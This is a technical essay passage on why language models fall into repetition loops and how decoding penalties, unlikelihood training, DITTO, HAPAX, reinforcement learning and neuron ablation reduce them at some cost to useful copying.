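Contrastive search compares the network's internal states instead of its tokens. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, take the k most probable candidates and choose the one with the highest value of

(1 − α) · p(v) − α · max_j cos(h_v, h_j).

h_v is the network's final state after reading candidate v, and h_j is its state at an earlier position j. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction, so the second term penalizes a candidate whose state is similar to any earlier state in the context. With α = 0, the method is greedy decoding.

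Su and colleagues used α = 0.6. Suppose a loop gives the copied token a probability of 0.99 and a state identical to an earlier one. The token's score is then 0.4 × 0.99 − 0.6, or about −0.20. A rival with a probability of 0.005 would win only if its maximum similarity to any earlier state were below about 0.34. In GPT-2, however, states within a sentence typically have similarities above 0.95.

This may be why contrastive search helped only partly with an ordinary GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Repeats made up 62% of four-token runs under greedy decoding and 32% under contrastive search. Human graders also rated the fluency of the contrastive search text at 2.29, compared with 3.32 for top-p sampling. Most of the improvement required changing the model. When Su and colleagues trained it to keep its states further apart, repeats fell to 0.3%, about the same as in human text.

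### Penalties compared with copy suppression

A copy-suppression head is more selective than most penalties. After "All's fair in love and", a presence penalty that covers the prompt lowers the logits of "fair", "in", "love" and "and", whereas GPT-2 Small's copy-suppression head L10H7 mainly lowers the logit of "love", which the model is about to predict.

The extra penalties hardly matter at that step, because lowering the logit of an unlikely token barely changes the probabilities. They matter later, when "in" or "and" is probably the correct next word again. The presence penalty still applies in full then, whereas L10H7 mostly doesn't suppress such words. L10H7 can also suppress related forms such as plurals, which a token penalty can't.

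A user can set a penalty high enough to overcome any amount of copying, while the strongest suppression heads measured in Pythia removed only about one logit. But training fits the heads to human text and not the penalty, so a penalty strong enough to end every loop can also prevent repeats that the text needs.

### Text that has to repeat

Code and data formats such as JSON depend on repeated symbols, including braces, commas and quotation marks. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON to match 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid. The multiplicative penalty reduced this to 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3.

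If the correct symbol has a positive logit z and leads an unused rival by g, the penalty makes greedy decoding choose the rival whenever

g < z(1 − 1/θ).

With z = 25 and θ = 1.3, the model makes a mistake wherever its lead is less than 5.8 logits. Even at θ = 1.1, the default in Ollama (a popular program for running models locally), the share of HumanEval programming problems that the same model solved fell from 59% to 47%.

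Limiting the penalty to recent text made the damage worse. In llama.cpp at θ = 1.3, 29% of the JSON outputs were valid when the penalty covered all earlier tokens, but only 12% were valid with the default window of 64 tokens. Hollows thinks the shorter window concentrates the penalty on symbols that the format still requires.

Applying the multiplicative penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits avoids most of this damage. It replaces a token's probability p with p^θ before rescaling, so the probability of an almost certain token hardly changes. JSON validity stayed at 97% at θ = 1.3. For the same reason, though, this version does little to break a confident loop. In the toy model's established loop, greedy decoding would choose the rival only if θ exceeded about 500. Hollows found that on four of seven models, no setting of this version up to 10 reduced repetition as much as the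 usual version did at θ = 1.15.

Penalties on repeated sequences allow individual symbols to recur but strongly discourage long copies. Weidmann and colleagues report that banning repeated n-grams lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's scores by more than ten percentage points on both GSM8K and the exam benchmark MMLU, while DRY left them about the same. But those tests rarely require long quotations. With λ = 1, DRY would subtract more than 20,000 from the logit of any token that would extend a 20-token match. Quotation marks interrupt a match only where they occur, so DRY still penalizes copying the words between them.

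Weidmann and colleagues also tested prompts that asked for exact copies. They count it as a benefit that DRY reduced the share of tokens extending an earlier sequence. But a correct copy must extend an earlier sequence at nearly every step, so a lower share could mean the model failed to copy the text. Copy accuracy would be a better measure.

### Repeating the idea in different words

A penalty on exact tokens leaves synonyms available. When Feucht and colleagues disabled token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied. A penalty might have a similar effect, since it lowers the scores of the original words while the concept-copying heads continue to promote their meaning. DRY may be especially likely to allow paraphrased repetition, because changing one word every few tokens keeps each match short and each penalty small.

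The existing tests would mostly miss the loop if a model switched from repeating a sentence to endlessly rewording it. Ginart and colleagues looked for strings that occurred at least 20 times, and Weidmann and colleagues' main measure counts only exact matches.

Some evidence from reasoning models suggests that token penalties don't solve the problem. Duan and colleagues recorded loops of argument in open models despite a mild multiplicative penalty. They didn't report the same test without a penalty, so the penalty may have prevented some loops. Contrastive search could detect a paraphrase, because two differently worded sentences can produce similar internal states, but Su and colleagues' repetition scores also count only exact n-grams, so they can't show whether it does.

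## Can training or editing the network remove loops without removing useful copying?

Sampling penalties don't change the network, so its copying heads still raise the probability of repeated text, and the penalty has to outweigh this effect at every step. Retraining or editing the network could reduce the effect at its source. But the same heads help a model reproduce quotations, surnames and variable names in code, and learn a task from examples in its prompt. Simply weakening them will damage this useful copying too. A better method would make the network treat the tenth copy of a sentence differently from the second mention of a name.

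### Penalizing words already used

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blame loops mainly on the standard training objective, which rewards a model only for the probability it gives the correct next token. They add a second term that penalizes it for giving probability to words it has already seen. The loss at position t is

L_t = −log p(x_t) − α Σ_{c ∈ C_t} log(1 − p(c)),

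where x_t is the correct token, C_t contains every earlier token in the passage except x_t, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose "Spanish" has already appeared, the correct next word is "German", and the model gives "Spanish" a probability of 90%. With α = 1, the second term adds 2.3 nats to the loss. At a probability of 10%, it would add only 0.1.

Ordinary training already pushes down the logits of wrong tokens. According to Welleck and colleagues' gradient formula, with α = 1 and one penalized token, the new term doubles that push. But human text contains few loops, so this loss rarely encounters one. They therefore add a second, sequence-level loss on text that the model writes itself:

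1. The model reads 50 tokens of a real article and writes 100 more by greedy decoding.
2. The training program marks every token in the continuation that belongs to a repeated n-gram.
3. It applies the penalty −log(1 − p) to each marked token.

They tested both losses on a 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Under greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word runs in its output were repeats. The first loss reduced this to 28.3%, the sequence-level loss alone to 13.7%, and the two together to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text. The sequence-level loss needed only 1,500 updates. It also reduced the share of repeats in a pretrained GPT-2 model's output from 50.6% to 4.2%.

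These gains came with little change in how often the model repeated recent words when predicting human text. In the standard model, 62.7% of next-word predictions repeated one of the previous 128 words, and the sequence-level loss alone lowered this only to 60.9%. The training's effect therefore seems fairly specific to the model's own repetitive output. But an average over all predictions could miss damage to the model's ability to copy long quotations, which are rare in Wikipedia articles.

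The first loss is less selective because it penalizes any earlier word that isn't the correct next one, even if that word would have been a reasonable choice. Xu and colleagues object that it discourages repetition even when the text needs it. They also found that models trained with both losses often wrote continuations barely related to the opening.

### Training on artificial loops

DITTO, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model on loops that they build by hand:

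1. They take a sentence from the training text, along with the text that comes before it, and repeat the sentence until it fills the model's context.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in every copy.
3. The loss compares each token's probability with its probability in the previous copy:

L = −log(1 − |p_n − λ p_{n−1}|).

Here p_n is the token's probability in the nth repeat, and training treats p_{n−1} as a constant. The loss is lowest when p_n = λ p_{n−1}. With λ = 1, the probability would stop rising from one copy to the next. With λ = 0.5, the value the researchers used for Wikipedia text, it should halve each time, so a token starting at 0.4 would fall to 0.2, then 0.1, and below 0.001 by the ninth repeat. They mixed this training equally with ordinary training for 10,000 steps.

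The table shows their comparison of the methods under greedy decoding. It includes ScaleGrad, which changes the training signal to favor words that haven't yet appeared in the text. MAUVE measures how closely a model's texts as a whole resemble human ones, and its maximum is 1.

| Training | Repeated four-word runs | Repeated sentences | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.2% | 14.5% | 25.68 | 0.34 |
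| Unlikelihood, first loss only | 28.3% | 7.4% | 26.98 | 0.57 |
| Unlikelihood, both losses | 7.6% | 0.05% | 25.95 | 0.48 |
| ScaleGrad | 23.0% | 5.2% | 25.84 | 0.74 |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% | 24.33 | 0.77 |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% | | |

DITTO left almost three times as many repeated phrases as unlikelihood training with both losses, but human judges preferred its text in 65% of comparisons. It was also the only method that improved perplexity, so there is no sign that it harmed useful copying on average. Xu and colleagues think the artificial loops teach a model to distinguish useful from useless repetition.

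They also tested DITTO on news summaries, which have to reuse names from the article. With a milder λ of 0.9, its summaries matched human ones slightly better than the standard model's did (ROUGE-L of 41.16 versus 40.83). This is weak evidence about copying, because ROUGE-L doesn't check names separately.

The most informative test repeated Xu and colleagues' original experiment on self-reinforcement. In models trained with unlikelihood or ScaleGrad, the probability of a sentence still rose with each copy in the context. In the DITTO model, it fell quickly, though DITTO had the advantage of training on the same kind of input. The unlikelihood and ScaleGrad models did repeat themselves less, so their training may have made loops less likely to start without making it easier for the model to leave one.

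Some texts repeat a line many times in a row, such as a song's refrain or a data file with identical rows. DITTO trains a model to avoid such repetition, and the tests on Wikipedia articles and news summaries would hardly show if the model became worse at writing these texts.

### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Later methods also score whole responses. In reinforcement learning, a model generates text, receives a numerical reward for it, and learns to make highly rewarded text more likely. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) combined reinforcement learning with the unlikelihood loss. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, which can be a response that loops.

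Liquid AI has reported the largest recent reduction in looping. It lowered the loop rate of its 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model from 15.0% to 0.4% through preference tuning followed by reinforcement learning, penalizing loops in both stages. Its later method, final token preference optimization, also targets loops. Reinforcement learning may do little without an explicit penalty for loops, since it hardly changed how often Phi-4-reasoning-plus looped in Pipis and colleagues' tests.

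In their usual forms, preference tuning and reinforcement learning probably act on a different part of the loop from unlikelihood training. They make a bad response less likely by lowering its log-probability, which pushes down each token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The unlikelihood penalty pushes in proportion to p. For a token deep inside a loop, with a probability of 0.99, these factors are 0.01 and 0.99. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning therefore act mostly on uncertain tokens, perhaps including the one where the model first returned to an earlier sentence. This would make loops rarer but do little to help a model leave one.

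Reinforcement learning can penalize only the loops that occur in the samples the model generates during training. If the model is trained on samples drawn at a temperature near 1, where loops are rare, it may still loop for users who choose a low temperature. A low loop rate doesn't show whether the model can still quote a contract accurately, so that needs a separate test.

### Removing the reward for copying

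*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes HAPAX, a method that changes what a model learns to copy. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The researchers designed the method to study how models learn from context, not to fix loops.

Standard training scores a model on every token. HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if the same two-token sequence, made up of that token and the one before it, appeared earlier in the passage. For example, when "Mrs Dursley" appears for the second time, the model still reads "Dursley", but its prediction of that word doesn't count toward the loss. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on 41.7 billion tokens, and the rule excluded 31.7% of those tokens from the loss. A stricter version, which also excluded near matches such as "National" with and without a space before it, left out 52.5%.

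HAPAX also gives the model an incentive to avoid copying. Suppose "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" once. The next time "Mrs" appears, the prediction counts toward the training loss only if a different token follows, such as "Potter", so "Dursley" is wrong in every case that counts. A model that learned this objective perfectly would never repeat a pair of tokens, which is the opposite of what an induction head does.

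The HAPAX models copied much less than the standard model. The researchers showed each model 25 random tokens, then the first 24 again, and checked whether it predicted the last one. After 5,000 training steps, the standard model did so 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A control model with the same number of tokens excluded at random scored 93.5%, so the drop in copying came from which tokens HAPAX excluded, not how many. At the end of training, the HAPAX model was 66% less accurate than the standard model on this test, and the stricter version was 89% less accurate.

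The HAPAX model's deficit was 86% at step 5,000, so some copying appears to have returned later even though the objective discouraged it. The researchers suggest that previous-token heads form partly for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a split word, and that later heads can use their output to find matches. When they inserted the output of a layer containing such a head into an untrained network, the strongest match by any later head rose from 0.076 to 0.122 on a scale from 0 to 1.

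HAPAX also changed the attention heads. In the standard model, 12 of 128 heads gave more than 80% of their attention, on average, to the token that an induction head would copy, while only one head in the HAPAX model did. Among the ten heads in each model that attended most to that token, six in the HAPAX model lowered its probability, compared with two in the standard model. These six behave like anti-induction heads, as we would expect from the objective. The researchers didn't test whether the heads respond to a prediction from earlier layers, as copy suppression requires.

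### What HAPAX costs

The table gives accuracy on several tasks, each with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Standard model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Find a person's name in a text | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Name a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Label the sentiment of a text | 64.6% | 17.4% |
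| Label sentiment, with the correct label missing from the examples | 2.7% | 36.8% |

The HAPAX model did much worse on the first two tasks, where the answer has to be copied from the prompt. On the first one, it did worse than picking a word at random. It did better on capitals and past tenses, where the model has to supply a new word. Across 34 tasks that don't require finding the answer in the input, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the standard model. At 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model was slightly ahead, with 25.2% compared with the standard model's 23.0%. The stricter version averaged 10.9%, perhaps because it excluded so much of the training text.

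The 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model scored slightly below the standard model when the examples included the correct answer, but when the researchers removed it, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the standard model 15.1%. The researchers conclude that the standard model gets some of its answers by copying labels. But the sentiment results suggest that the HAPAX model is biased against repeating a label. Its sentiment accuracy doubled when the correct label was missing from the examples, which shouldn't make the task easier. Some of its lead may therefore come from avoiding earlier answers instead of understanding the task better.

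The model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. At step 5,000, its loss was 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for the standard model and 2.70 for the control. On average, it gave the correct token about a third of the probability that the standard model did. The finished HAPAX model had a lower loss than the standard one at positions where copying couldn't supply the answer, so most of the increase in loss came from tokens that useful copying predicts.

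Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. In two further runs, this score rose to about 0.42 nats in standard models, but in HAPAX models it stayed near zero and later turned negative. HAPAX models can still learn many tasks from examples, so the score seems to measure mainly copying.

The researchers had each model continue 100 passages of web text for up to 128 tokens, and GPT-4o-mini rated the results for fluency. It rated 84% of the standard model's continuations as not fluent. The HAPAX model produced "somewhat fluent" text 70% more often. In the published examples, the standard model soon starts repeating itself, while the HAPAX model continues the story. This suggests that HAPAX reduces loops, but the researchers didn't count them, and fluency ratings can't show how large the reduction is.

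The HAPAX models still formed heads that copy whole words or meanings. If those heads can keep a model paraphrasing itself in a loop, HAPAX might prevent only exact repetition.

### Why training restores the heads

The researchers first tried to suppress induction heads more directly, by penalizing any head that attended to the token an induction head would copy. When they applied the penalty to random sequences, the heads avoided that pattern on those sequences but still copied in natural text. When they applied it to the training text, the pattern weakened everywhere, but the model could still copy because it had learned to attend one position later and get the same information there.

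In a 160-million-parameter model, the researchers also gave induction heads new random weights whenever they appeared. The model ended up with about three times as many strong induction heads as it would have otherwise. When they also reset the training algorithm's record of past updates for those heads, training stalled and every head moved towards the induction pattern.

If copying improves predictions, training restores it. Editing the model after training avoids this problem, but further fine-tuning could undo the edit. HAPAX had a more lasting effect because it changed which predictions training rewarded.

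### Switching off neurons layer by layer

Another way to edit a trained model is to turn off repetition neurons. Doan and colleagues zeroed up to 250 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, choosing repetition neurons from the first, middle or last fifth of its layers. They then tested whether the model could still learn from ten examples to label strings and word pairs as patterned or random, using the arbitrary labels "Foo" and "Bar".

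The table shows the change in recall, in percentage points, for cases where the correct answer was "patterned". Recall is the share of those cases that the model labels correctly. The last column gives the effect of ablating the top 3% of induction heads, about 31 heads.

| Pattern | Middle-layer neurons | Last-layer neurons | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair, such as XHXH | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
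| Repeated letter, such as VDDD | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
| Mirrored string, such as XBVBX | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| A fruit, then an animal | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
| A vegetable, then a vehicle | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

Ablating neurons in the first layers made almost no difference. Ablating the last-layer neurons and the induction heads together lowered recall by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues take this as evidence that the two work in sequence.

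Ablating the heads also made the model answer "random" more often, so the drop in recall for patterned strings overstates how much ability it lost. On repeated pairs, recall fell by 76.7 points for patterned strings but rose by 14.5 for random ones. The test had equal numbers of each, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points. On mirrored strings, with five examples instead of ten, overall accuracy fell by only about 7 points.

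Doan and colleagues then took 100 looping outputs and switched off the neurons from the point where the repetition began. Switching off last-layer neurons reduced the number of repetitive outputs by up to 40%. Switching off middle-layer neurons also reduced it, but they show this only in a graph. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads also cut repetition sharply, but switching off more brought some of it back. That increase fits the GPT-2 experiment in which removing induction heads made the text more repetitive.

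They recommend switching off the middle-layer neurons, and tests on more practical tasks partly support this. In sentiment classification with five examples, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.889 with all neurons on, 0.896 without the middle-layer neurons and 0.857 without the last-layer ones. In translation from Czech, German and Chinese without examples, switching off the middle-layer neurons changed BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by less than one point, while switching off the last-layer ones lowered it by 6 to 12 points.

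But the results don't support the claim that this edit reduces repetition in translation. The share of distinct word pairs in the translations fell slightly for all three languages, so repetition rose slightly. The share fell further without the last-layer neurons. Ordinary translations seldom loop, so this doesn't contradict the results on looping text, but those results lack support from a practical task.

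None of these tasks requires a model to reproduce a long passage exactly. Recognizing "XHXH" as a pattern is a different skill from copying a paragraph or reusing a function name throughout a program. The middle-layer edit seems to preserve learning from examples on these tasks, but its effect on quotation and code is unknown.

### What changes inside the network

No published study seems to compare copying or suppression heads before and after applying a method designed to stop loops. The HAPAX study comes closest, but it compares separately trained models and doesn't measure loops. The table shows where each method acts and what researchers checked afterward.

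| Method | Where it acts | What researchers checked inside |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling penalties | Logits only | Nothing, since the network is unchanged |
| Unlikelihood training | All weights | No heads, but self-reinforcement remained |
| DITTO | All weights | No heads, but self-reinforcement reversed |
| Liquid AI's preference tuning and reinforcement learning | Model weights | No published analysis of heads |
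| Repetition dropout | Attention to repeated words during training | No analysis of heads |
| HAPAX | All weights, through the choice of scored tokens | Fewer copying heads, more heads that oppose copying |
| Scaling down induction heads | Output of copying heads | No check on how suppression heads respond |
| Switching off repetition neurons | Selected MLP neurons | Separate and joint ablations with induction heads |

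No method in the table deliberately strengthens suppression heads. Ortu and colleagues strengthened them by multiplying their attention, but they did this on prompts containing false statements, not on loops.

DITTO could have worked by making copying heads stop acting after a few repeats, by strengthening suppression heads, or by training the last layers to discount a token that has repeated too often. In the toy model of an induction head, a token that starts at a probability of 0.1 reaches 0.92 with five earlier copies in a 200-token context. DITTO's target after five halvings is about 0.003. Suppression alone would have to remove about 8 logits to reach that target, while the strongest suppression heads in a small Pythia model removed 1.1. Ordinary suppression heads therefore seem unlikely to achieve this with only slight adjustments.

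Testing a model before and after DITTO could distinguish these possibilities. After one earlier copy, the induction heads should still attend to the word that came next in that copy and raise its logit, because names and quotations depend on this. After five copies, the heads might have stopped attending to that word, which would mean that the network had learned to switch copying off. If they still raised its logit just as much, something later in the network must be cancelling the increase. The test should also include exact quotation of passages that contain a repeated line, since a network that merely counts repeats would fail there.
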